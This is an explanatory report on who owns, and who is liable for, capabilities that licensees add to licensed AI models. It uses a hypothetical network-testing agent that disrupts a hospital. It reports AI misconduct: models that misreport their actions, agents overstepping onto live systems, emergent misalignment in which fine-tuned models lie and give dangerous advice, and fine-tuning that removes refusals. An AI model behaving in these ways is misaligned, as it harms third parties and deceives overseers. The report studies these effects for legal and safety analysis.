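# Who Owns and Answers for Capabilities a Licensed AI Model Gains Downstream

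## What does it mean for a licensed model to gain a capability downstream?

Companies that train large AI models often license them to other companies, and many licensees change what they receive. A law firm might train a general language model further on contracts. A security company might add software that lets the model probe computer networks. If the result can do something that the original did badly or not at all, the model has gained a capability downstream. The company that trained the original is upstream, and everyone who builds on it is downstream. This raises the legal questions of who owns the improved model and who pays if it hurts someone. Property law and liability law apply different tests, so the company that owns the model may not be the one that has to pay.

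### Weights, and two ways to reach them

A language model is, for most purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. Text passes through layers of small processing units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. A company that has the finished weights and enough hardware to run them has a working copy of the model.

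Most customers never get the model's weights and instead send requests to the developer's servers, through a chat window or an API (a channel by which one program calls another). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a range of access from models that nobody outside the developer can use, through these hosted services, to weights that anyone may download. In the middle of this range, some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, so the customer gets its own model without holding the weights. The developer can still monitor how the customer uses that model and can switch it off.

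Downloading ends that control, because a hosting site can take a model down but can't reach the copies people have already made. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that the developer of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) can no longer see what people do with it, and that a fix helps only the downstream users who choose to install it. Open-weight models can still come with restrictive licences, as Meta's Llama models do. Vendors can also ship one set of weights to many licensees to run on their own machines. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, propose making this safer by hiding a different mark in each licensee's copy. Without such a mark, a vendor that finds a leaked copy can show that the model is its own but not which licensee leaked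 it.

### How a licensee changes a model

**Fine-tuning** is further training. The licensee starts with the developer's weights and gives the model examples from the relevant field, or rewards it for good answers, and the training algorithm continues to adjust the weights. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The result is a file as large as the original, in which each weight is the developer's value plus the licensee's change.

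**Adapters** get to much the same place more cheaply. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a small addition. Take one of the many tables of weights in a model and call it W₀. Full fine-tuning turns it into W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW has as many entries as W₀ itself. Hu and colleagues guessed that useful changes have a simple structure, and so built ΔW by multiplying two thin tables, B and A:

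W = W₀ + BA

In GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, such a table can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they hold about 98,000 numbers. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the tables this way, which cut the file they had to save for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

An adapter does nothing without the base model under it. One server can keep a single unchanged base in memory and run many customers' adapters on top. The licensee can also add BA into W₀, which produces a file with exactly the same shape as the original and nothing to mark what was added. Anyone who kept BA can subtract it and get W₀ back. In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and in reinforcement learning (training by reward),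 but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. So for much downstream work, the licensee can keep the same capability in a separate file or merge it into the base weights. This should concern anyone who wants ownership to depend on whether the two contributions can be separated, because the answer may depend on how the licensee packages them.

**Merging** combines the weights of several models into one without further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys the methods. The simplest averages the models' corresponding weights. Another subtracts a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and adds the difference to another model derived from the same base, which transfers a skill to that model. The merged models may come from companies that have never dealt with each other.

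**Distillation** trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Only the student's weights change, and none of the teacher's weights are copied into it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) records that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to fine-tune models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Each of those students therefore contains the work of two companies, although DeepSeek contributed only text. Distillation takes a modest amount of compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a similar exercise, with a student of 8 billion weights, took about 8.5×10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). About 97% of that compute went to generating the text with the huge teacher, and very little to training the student.

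**Scaffolding** is ordinary software that runs a model in a loop without changing its weights. It gives the model a goal, carries out the step the model proposes (such as a web search or network scan), stores the result, passes it back and prompts the model for the next step. Without the loop, the same model would only produce a paragraph of advice. Engineers call the combination of model and scaffolding an agent.

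| Method | Do the base model's weights change? | What the licensee ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | A complete new set of weights |
| Adapter | Only if the licensee folds it in | A small file that needs the base |
| Merging | Yes | One set of weights with several parents |
| Distillation | The student's do, the teacher's don't | A student trained on the teacher's text |
| Scaffolding | No | Software that calls the model |

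People combine and repeat these steps, so "the licensee" may in practice be several licensees in succession. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg's *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public library for them. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants across five generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models drew 21% of Hugging Face downloads, and that models modified two or more times drew 7%.

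A model can also become more dangerous without gaining new capabilities. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a downstream company can undo that training, sometimes by accident, because fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken the refusals. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) distinguishes modifications that raise a model's capabilities from those that weaken the developer's safeguards. After an accident, it can be hard to tell which of the two happened.

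### The parties

The developer trains and releases the original model. The licensee modifies it or builds on it under a licence. The deployer uses the model, or a product made from it, in its business. The user, often one of the deployer's employees, gives the system its instructions. The injured third party took no part in any of these activities. Writers use these names differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the company that adapts the model, whereas the EU's AI Act reserves that word for whoever puts the system to use.

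The chain is awkward for lawyers because different parties have the knowledge and the control. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' weak points but not how people will use the models. The companies that adapt a model for the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and less expert. End users know their own purposes best but may never have heard of the weak points.

### Licence, sale and liability

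A sale transfers ownership, so the buyer of a lathe may alter it, lend it or resell it. Under a licence, the owner keeps the underlying rights and permits the licensee, on set terms, to do certain things the owner could otherwise forbid. A company with a licensed model on its own servers therefore has a copy but is not necessarily free to do as it likes with it. How much the developer could forbid without a licence depends on whether the law recognises property in model weights, which is disputed.

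Liability to strangers mostly falls under tort law, which covers civil wrongs that don't depend on a contract. Victims ordinarily sue for negligence, and must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and thereby caused the harm. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove carelessness. Here it applies mainly to companies that sell defective products. American courts recognise three kinds of defect: the product departs from its own design, the design is unreasonably dangerous, or the warnings are inadequate.

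Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act, and that the link between the two is close enough for the law to count it. An upstream defendant will often argue that someone else's later, unforeseeable act broke the link.

Several defendants may be liable for one injury. Under joint and several liability, each owes the victim the whole sum, and whoever pays can seek shares from the rest. Many American states have limited this rule, so that some defendants owe only their own share. The companies can also agree to an indemnity, a promise by one to cover another's losses or legal claims. An indemnity moves the cost between the companies but does not reduce what the victim can claim, since the victim signed no contract with them.

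### Why the two answers can differ

Suppose a builder rents an excavator and welds steel plates along the arm because it is too weak for the job. The plates probably now belong to the rental company, since nobody can remove them without wrecking the arm. A week later a bad weld fails and the bucket falls on a passer-by. The builder is liable for the careless work. The rental company owes nothing for the weld, even though it gained the plates. If the machine had come with a crack that a routine inspection would have caught, and the crack had helped bring the arm down, the company might be liable along with the builder, but its ownership of the plates would not change.

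Ownership concerns who may use, sell or withhold the altered model, while liability concerns whose conduct or product caused the damage. Ownership can be evidence of liability, because owners often have control, but it doesn't settle who is liable.

### The worked case

A developer trains a model with 3×10²⁶ FLOP and releases the weights under a licence that lets licensees keep their modifications. A licensee with $20 million in assets fine-tunes the model with 2×10²² FLOP, then builds an agent that tests computer networks for faults, a task the original model did poorly. A customer runs the agent, which disrupts a hospital's systems. Patients suffer injuries, and losses total $100 million.

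The licensee's computing is one fifteen-thousandth of the developer's, but more than twenty times the distillation estimate above. Whether such a ratio helps determine who made the capability is a separate, hard question.

The developer's interests in ownership and liability conflict. On ownership, it wants to establish that its weights are still its property inside the agent and that the licence gave away only the changes. When the hospital sues, the developer wants the court to see a new product with a new skill that somebody else added. The licensee has the opposite problem. It wants to sell the product and keep it from competitors, so it says that it created the skill, but once the claims arrive it would rather stress how much the agent relies on the base model and what the developer failed to warn about. The customer, as deployer, wants to show that it ran the agent as instructed, and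 it looks for an indemnity from somebody. It also has an interest in the ownership question, since it could lose the use of the agent if the developer and licensee fall out.

Whoever owns the weights, the hospital and its patients need a defendant who can pay, and the licensee, leaving insurance aside, is $80 million short. Suppose a court finds the customer not liable and assigns 70% of the responsibility to the licensee and 30% to the developer. If each owes only its own share, the developer pays $30 million, the licensee pays its $20 million and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the remaining half of the losses. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full $100 million from the developer, which may then pursue the licensee for $70 million but recover only $20 million. The developer then bears $80 million of the losses, although the court assigned it only 30% of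 the responsibility.

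## How can one tell which party a new capability came from?

The 70/30 split of responsibility in the hospital case was only an assumption. A real court would want to know what each company did to produce an agent that can test networks, and the two companies would give opposite answers. The licensee may have taught the model something new, or it may have found a better way to use a skill the model already had from the developer's training. The difference is a matter of degree, but experiments can help estimate it.

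### Created or drawn out

One rough test is how much the licensee had to supply. If a few hundred examples make a skill appear, they can hardly contain the whole skill, so most of it was probably already in the weights and the licensee drew it out. If the skill appears only after the licensee adds a large amount of information that the developer never used, the licensee has a better claim to have created it.

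O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, came close to a controlled experiment on this, because they chose what the base model learned. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got ordinary data, and the others got data from which documents on hazardous biology had been removed. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the main training documents. The filtered models matched the ordinary one on unrelated subjects but knew much less about hazardous biology. Fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of material on that subject, over 10,000 steps, did not readily restore the knowledge. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards that a developer adds after a model has learned something, usually with far less effort than this, so it matters whether the knowledge is suppressed or absent.

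Those 300 million tokens are about one eighteen-hundredth of the original training data. The licensee in the hospital case used a much smaller fraction of the developer's compute, one fifteen-thousandth, which weakly suggests that it mostly drew out abilities the base model already had. The evidence is weak because the licensee's run is far larger in absolute terms, and because testing networks probably depends less on a stock of facts than answering biology questions does. But Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, think fine-tuning usually draws out existing abilities, rarely changing what a model can do underneath and mostly adding a thin "wrapper" on top.

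A new capability is harder to attribute when it depends on scaffolding. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A licensee that attaches a search tool therefore supplies the information, while the base model supplies the ability to read and apply it. I doubt that "created" or "drawn out" describes this capability well, since neither contribution is useful to the customer alone.

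A developer that removed the relevant training data might also argue that a capability can't be its own, but the strength of that argument depends on how thorough the removal was. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, and the model did about as well on biology tests as a comparable OpenAI model trained without the cut. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the evidence as favouring filters that remove a whole scientific domain over filters aimed at niche topics. They leave open whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined, as in offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity, the field the hospital agent works in.

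### How much do licensees add?

In 2023 the standard answer was "a lot, for very little money". Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results on fine-tuning, tools, prompting and scaffolding, and converted them into one unit. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and someone then enhances it. Let C′ be the compute that an unenhanced model would need in order to perform as well. The compute-equivalent gain is

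CEG = C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues measured an enhancement's gain as the multiple of training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain above 5 and some exceeded 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain above 20 on some tests for about 0.1% of the training compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also apply to particular tests, whereas more training tends to improve performance on most tasks.

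Still, the unit helps show why compute, though easy to count and therefore attractive for legal thresholds, is a poor guide to who added what. Suppose the hospital licensee's work had a gain of 5 on network testing. To match it by training alone, the developer would have needed another 1.2×10²⁷ FLOP, four times what it originally used. The licensee used 2×10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of one percent of the computing, but contributed more than the developer did when measured by the effect on network testing.

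More recent measurements of scaffolding (many papers call it a "harness") seem to contradict each other. Some show large gaps between scaffolds running the same model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on one coding test Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under one scaffold and 34% under another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of three scaffolds and five models by Starace, who fixed the analysis in advance and found gaps of up to 28 points between scaffolds on the same model. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of data analysis in biology, Claude Opus 4.5 got 38.4% of tasks right with a basic scaffold, 48.1% with Anthropic's Claude Code and 61.7% with a specialised one.

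Other studies find almost no gain from scaffolds. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models attempted 642 coding tasks under three scaffolds. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. However, one model used twice as many tokens per solved task under one scaffold as under another. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared three well-known scaffolds with a minimal one, using four models. None of the three raised any model's success rate, and in five of the twelve comparisons the well-known scaffold did clearly worse than the minimal one.

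Part of the explanation is that newer models depend less on the scaffold. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), reported scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Some large gaps also come more from bad scaffolds than from good ones. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) mentions a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. Other differences are due to chance. In the same paper's main experiment, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold.

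A general-purpose scaffold may add very little to a strong 2026 model's score, while a specialised one in an unusual field may add twenty points. The fair "before" score is that of the base model with a minimal scaffold, rather than the base model alone, because a licensee shouldn't get credit for points that any customer would have gained by connecting the model to a command line. Several of these studies use mini-swe-agent as the minimal scaffold, which gives the model a single command-line tool.

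OpenAI, a developer, made the most thorough attempt to find out how capable fine-tuning can make a model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss, before its release, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools and assumed an adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

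Biology scores rose substantially, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the end of refusals and to the browsing tool rather than to new knowledge. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the human expert baseline. An evaluator who only compared scores before and after would attribute the whole difference to the fine-tuning.

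In cybersecurity, the original model hadn't refused anything, so there was much less to gain. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from student and public competitions, then tested it on a separate set of professional-level puzzles. Its score rose by less than the margin of error. Supervised training on successful solutions and extra scaffolding each added at most four points. On simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Most of the failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. The developer had already trained the model heavily on such general skills, so a licensee had little left to draw out.

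Overall, the modified models performed below OpenAI's own o3, and the company's safety group judged that they did not reach its "High" risk level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That result covers one model in one year, and a licensee can draw more capability out of a stronger base model. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan wrote in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI models had arguably overtaken all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

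### Changes that nobody asked for

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the licensee never meant to touch. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model also praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it didn't arise in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

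Later work has widely reproduced emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares training on insecure code with training on secure code in four model families. Alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts outside those subjects.

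The licensee's data clearly triggered the bad behaviour, since matched data without the flaws did not, but the data contain nothing about Nazis. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found what they call a "toxic persona" among the patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger after the training. Artificially strengthening this pattern in the original model made it misbehave too, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced the misbehaviour. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. Because the score a model receives in that training carries very little information, the researchers suggest that the training may draw on something already present in the model. Two hundred harmless examples were enough to undo the effect of the insecure code.

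Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents from an open training collection for text that activates such patterns, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. It seems that the developer's training created a disposition that the licensee's training then brought out, without either company intending it.

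Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied distillation by misaligning a teacher model and having it train a student on harmless prompts. The student became misaligned even when it wrote all the training text itself and the teacher only scored its words. By varying the teacher and the data separately, they could partly distinguish their effects. The teacher determined which tasks and subjects were most affected, while the data determined how much misalignment the student acquired. Teacher and student started from the same model in these experiments, so the result may not apply to companies that use different base models.

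Side effects can be less dramatic and harder to spot. *SoK* (2025), a study of AI models that write code, reports that fine-tuning on text unrelated to code made the models' programs more vulnerable to attack, even though the programs worked as well as before or better. The hospital licensee's agent could similarly pass every functional test and still act recklessly on a live network. Williams and colleagues note that upstream companies are also unlikely to foresee every modification, so both companies may honestly say they didn't expect the behavior.

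### An attribution example

Suppose someone measures the hospital agent's parts on a set of network-testing tasks:

| What runs | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10% |
| Base with fine-tuning | 35% |
| Base with scaffolding | 30% |
| Base with both | 70% |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding or both, without the base | 0% |

Measuring each company's contribution by how far the score drops without it can count the same points twice. If the model scores 70 with the licensee's additions and 10 without them, the licensee can claim 60 points. But without the base model the score drops to 0, so the developer can claim all 70. Together, the two companies claim 130 points out of 70.

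Combining the parts can also add to the gain. Fine-tuning alone adds 25 points and scaffolding alone adds 20, but the two together add 60, which is 15 more than the sum of their separate gains. Those 15 points also have to be credited to someone.

Game theory has a standard way to divide a joint product, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. Let the parts join one at a time, credit each with the change in the score when it arrives, and average over every possible order:

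| Order of joining | Base | Fine-tuning | Scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, fine-tuning, scaffolding | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Base, scaffolding, fine-tuning | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning, base, scaffolding | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Scaffolding, base, fine-tuning | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding, base | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaffolding, fine-tuning, base | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **37.5** | **17.5** | **15** |

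The licensee did the fine-tuning and built the scaffolding, so it gets 17.5 + 15 = 32.5 points. The shares add up to 70, as they should.

If we count the licensee's work as a single contribution, there are only two possible orders. When the base comes first, the licensee's work adds 60. When the licensee's work comes first, it adds nothing, and adding the base then accounts for all 70. The licensee's average is therefore 30, which is 2.5 points less than when we count its work as two contributions.

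The developer can also shift the shares by splitting up its own work. Suppose it counts initial training and later instruction training separately, and the model passes nothing without both. If the licensee's work still counts as one contribution, there are three in total, and the licensee adds its 60 points only when it joins last, which happens in a third of the orders. Its share falls to 20. The agent hasn't changed, but the licensee's contribution can be 60, 32.5, 30 or 20 points, depending on the question and on how people count contributions.

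### Why no number settles the legal question

Agreeing on a method would stop the parties from picking whichever count suits them, but the agreed number would still depend on what the base model is compared with. The example assumes that without this base model the licensee would have had nothing, but it might have used a competitor's. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. If a rival base model would have brought the hospital agent to 65%, the developer's contribution could reasonably be put at 70 points, compared with having no base model, or at 5 points, compared with having the rival's.

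The bigger difficulty is that knowing which party a capability came from doesn't establish which party was at fault. Suppose the agent disrupted the hospital because the licensee left out a rule confining it to the machines under test. Adding the rule might not have changed the score on the network tasks at all, but leaving it out could be the entire basis for a negligence claim. Or suppose the developer knew that the base model misreports what it has done and didn't disclose this. The 70% doesn't reflect that failure either. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability in this area, and negligence depends on whether a party took reasonable care, which a benchmark doesn't measure.

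Ownership doesn't depend on the points either. The licence in the hospital case lets the licensee keep its modifications, whether they are worth 60 points or 20.

Measurements like these can still settle narrower disputes of fact. The 10% figure is relevant if the developer claims that its model couldn't test networks at all, and the jump to 70% is relevant if the licensee claims that most of the capability came from the base model. The measurements may also bear on what a company should have expected. A developer that has fine-tuned its own model to see how dangerous it can get, as OpenAI did, will struggle to claim that it never considered such modifications.

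### Evidence of where a model came from

The parties may disagree about which base model is inside the agent and what the licensee did to it, and all of the above assumes that they agree. A licensee has a reason to say that the model is its own if it has broken its licence, and to say that it ran the developer's model unchanged if there has been an accident.

The source of a capability is easiest to trace when an investigator can inspect the agent's weights. Comparing files shows whether the weights are identical to the public ones. If they differ but have the same shape, the investigator can subtract the public weights to see what changed. An adapter that the licensee has merged into the weights should still be detectable in the difference because its changes have a simple structure, although later training or rounding would make that structure harder to see. Casper and colleagues describe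 statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone.

These tests have gaps in the hard cases. According to Casper and colleagues, existing work on lineage concentrates on models with a single parent and doesn't address merged models. Distillation is also difficult, because the student's design may be quite different from its teacher's. Someone who hides a model's origin may defeat the tests. Measuring how much each of several parents contributed is an unsolved problem, so even a perfect family tree wouldn't give the shares in the example above.

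Developers can plant a fingerprint, or watermark, in a model before they release it. It may be an odd response to a secret prompt, or a faint pattern of noise spread across the weights. The per-licensee marks that Liu and colleagues propose are of this kind. Casper and colleagues warn that common modifications can make current watermarks undetectable. These include fine-tuning, merging, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely), all of which licensees do for ordinary reasons. The sturdier marks remain vulnerable to distillation.

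Often the investigator has no access to the model's weights and can only send requests to the service. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for image generators in that situation. The investigator requests many images from the same prompt, estimates how many independent ways the images can vary near each one, and compares the resulting profile with the base model's. The paper evaluates the test on five adapters and five unrelated models.

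The test scored 0.855 on AUROC, a standard measure, when telling the base model or its adaptations from unrelated models. Given one related and one unrelated model picked at random, it would rank them correctly about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored a perfect 1.000 when telling the untouched base from an adapted version, but its F1 score on that task, which penalises both false alarms and misses once the investigator sets a cut-off, was 0.943. Ten models is a small sample, and Cheung and colleagues assume that the suspect used the ordinary adapter method and made no special effort to evade the test. The result also depends somewhat on how strongly the service applies the adapter. A court shouldn't apply these figures to a language model that tests networks.

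Error rates matter more when nobody has a particular suspect. Suppose a lineage test wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, and a developer runs it on the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues traced on Hugging Face. If almost all of them are unrelated to the developer's model, the test will wrongly flag more than 18,000. A positive result is much stronger evidence against a company that other facts already implicate.

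Records made at the time avoid most of this guesswork. A careful licensee would keep the exact base weights, its training data, the adapter as a separate file, each version of the scaffolding and a log of everything the agent did. Cryptographers are working on "proof of training", which would let a company prove that it followed a stated training process without revealing the data. Casper and colleagues judge it too expensive for runs with trillions of pieces of data, and for now it can mostly verify simple facts, such as whether certain data went in. Ordinary logs cost little, but the company that keeps them can edit or lose them, which makes it harder for whichever side has the burden of proof to prove its case.

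An expert who has the parts can rerun the experiment from the example, testing the base model alone, with each addition, and with both. Open weights help because copies of the base model stay available. The tests need to be large. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, one model solved 30 of 58 task chains, or 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 64%, so a test of that size could easily miss a real gain of ten points. The tasks must also be absent from the training data. Wallace and colleagues left two sets of puzzles out of their results for the modified model because it had trained on them.

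An evaluation may miss changes that fine-tuning caused. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to at most about 2% of standard test questions. When the prompts resembled the coding data, the rates were 25% for one model and 43% for the other. A before-and-after evaluation that used only the standard questions would have found little or no effect from the fine-tuning.

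For a particular accident, the log of the agent's actions is probably more useful than any benchmark. An expert can replay the hospital incident, swapping one part at a time, to see whether the failure persists. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* gives some idea of what to expect when the scaffold is swapped. Of the 264 cases in which a model failed under two different scaffolds, it first failed at the same request in 139. A failure that persists under a new scaffold points towards the model or the task, while one that disappears points towards the original scaffold, although the expert would need several replays to rule out chance. The expert would then have to swap the fine-tuning to separate the effects of the licensee's training from those of the developer's.

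Companies may not want to produce such evidence. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, and a licensee has much the same reason not to measure side effects. But a licensee that never tests the base model separately will find it harder to show, when the hospital sues, that the fault was there before it modified the model.

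## Can anyone own model weights?

The licence in the hospital case lets the licensee keep its modifications, but a licence can't create property. If nobody has a legal right to stop others from copying the weights, "keep" means only that the developer promises not to sue. That right would have to come from copyright, trade secret law, EU database protection or unfair competition law. Patents can cover a new training method, but *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) considers them a poor fit for what a model learns, because much of that learning builds up through use rather than through a distinct act of invention.

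### Copyright

Copyright lets an author stop others from copying or adapting an original work, such as a novel or a computer program. A file of weights resembles a program because it makes a computer do something, but there are two serious objections to treating weights as a program.

One obstacle to copyright in model weights is that no human wrote the numbers. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, reports that the US Copyright Office refuses to register purely AI-generated works, and that in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Thaler had named his machine as the sole author of a picture, so the case leaves open how much human direction is enough. Training a model involves plenty of human direction, since engineers choose the data, the design and the settings. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected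 databases?* accepts that such high-level control might make them authors, but notes that they often can't predict or interpret the result. This differs from photography, where the photographer doesn't place every dot of colour but can see what the picture shows.

The other objection is that weights are functional. The US Copyright Act excludes systems, processes and methods of operation. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system didn't stop readers from using the system. Courts later applied the same distinction to software. Under *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a court comparing two programs first sets aside ideas, processes and anything that efficiency dictates. In *Lotus v. Borland*, a court refused to protect a spreadsheet's menu commands. McCabe concludes that weights are wholly functional. Similarly, under EU law, a form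 dictated by technical function isn't original, and Wolters Kluwer treats this as the harder obstacle.

The lack of human choice is a better objection to copyright in weights than "weights are just numbers", because a compiled program is also just numbers and copyright protects it. A programmer chooses among many ways to write a sorting routine, whereas the training algorithm sets a weight to 0.013 because that value reduces the model's mistakes. Still, McCabe is more confident than his cases warrant. None of them decided whether a developer holds copyright in its weights, and a court could find enough creative choice in the selection of training data to give the weights some protection.

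American law calls a work derivative if it recasts, transforms or adapts an earlier one and includes protected expression from it. If a model's base weights contain no protected expression, a fine-tuned version can't be a derivative work of them, and the developer has no copyright claim to the base weights, the merged file or the adapter. The licensee has no stronger claim to its adapter, because an algorithm chose those numbers too. Its best copyright claim is to what its staff wrote, such as training examples and scaffolding code. A claim to scaffolding written by an AI is doubtful.

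If a court did recognise copyright in the base weights, the merged file would be a strong candidate for a derivative work. If the licensee had changed only some of the tables, as Hu and colleagues did, the rest would be exact copies. The adapter on its own contains none of the base weights. It is useless without them, but that doesn't make it a copy, just as a reader's notes on a novel don't copy the novel even though they are useless without it.

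Under section 103 of the US Copyright Act, the maker of a derivative work owns only the material they added, and section 103(a) denies protection to any part of the work that uses someone else's copyrighted material unlawfully. For example, someone who translates a novel without permission can't sue a pirate for copying the translation.

A licensee that breaches its licence could fall under this rule if the breach is also copyright infringement. Each merged weight is the developer's number plus the licensee's change, so the licensee would struggle to show that any altered part is free of the unlawful use. An adapter in a separate file might keep its protection. The developer would not acquire the licensee's changes in either case, because the rule removes protection but doesn't transfer it.

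Developers have reason to worry about section 103(a) too, because they train on other people's work. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), which McCabe discusses, Judge Alsup called training on copyrighted books "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use, which needs no licence. He did not excuse the permanent library of pirated books that Anthropic kept, and Mills reports that the company settled for $1.5 billion. Thomson Reuters won a ruling against Ross, a former rival in legal research that had trained its software on Thomson Reuters' case summaries. An appeals court upheld it in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The Bartz and Ross decisions may be compatible, because Ross made a search tool and not a generative model.

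Even if the training was unlawful, section 103(a) should affect the weights only if they contain the training material in some form.

### Does a model contain what it learned from?

An English court considered a version of this question when Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim, that the training infringed its copyright, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. That left a claim under a rule against importing or distributing an "article" that one has reason to believe is an "infringing copy".

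According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), Getty accepted that the weights stored no copies of its pictures but argued that they were still an infringing copy. Under the statute, an article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, and Getty said that making these weights had involved copying its pictures.

In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an article can be intangible, which would include a file of weights. But she held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they had never contained the copyrighted works. She described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

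Stability needed to win that point. According to the law firm Paul Weiss's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge treated offering the weights for download in the UK, and the downloads themselves, as importation. She also found that Stability would have known, or had reason to know, that the model was an infringing copy if it had been one.

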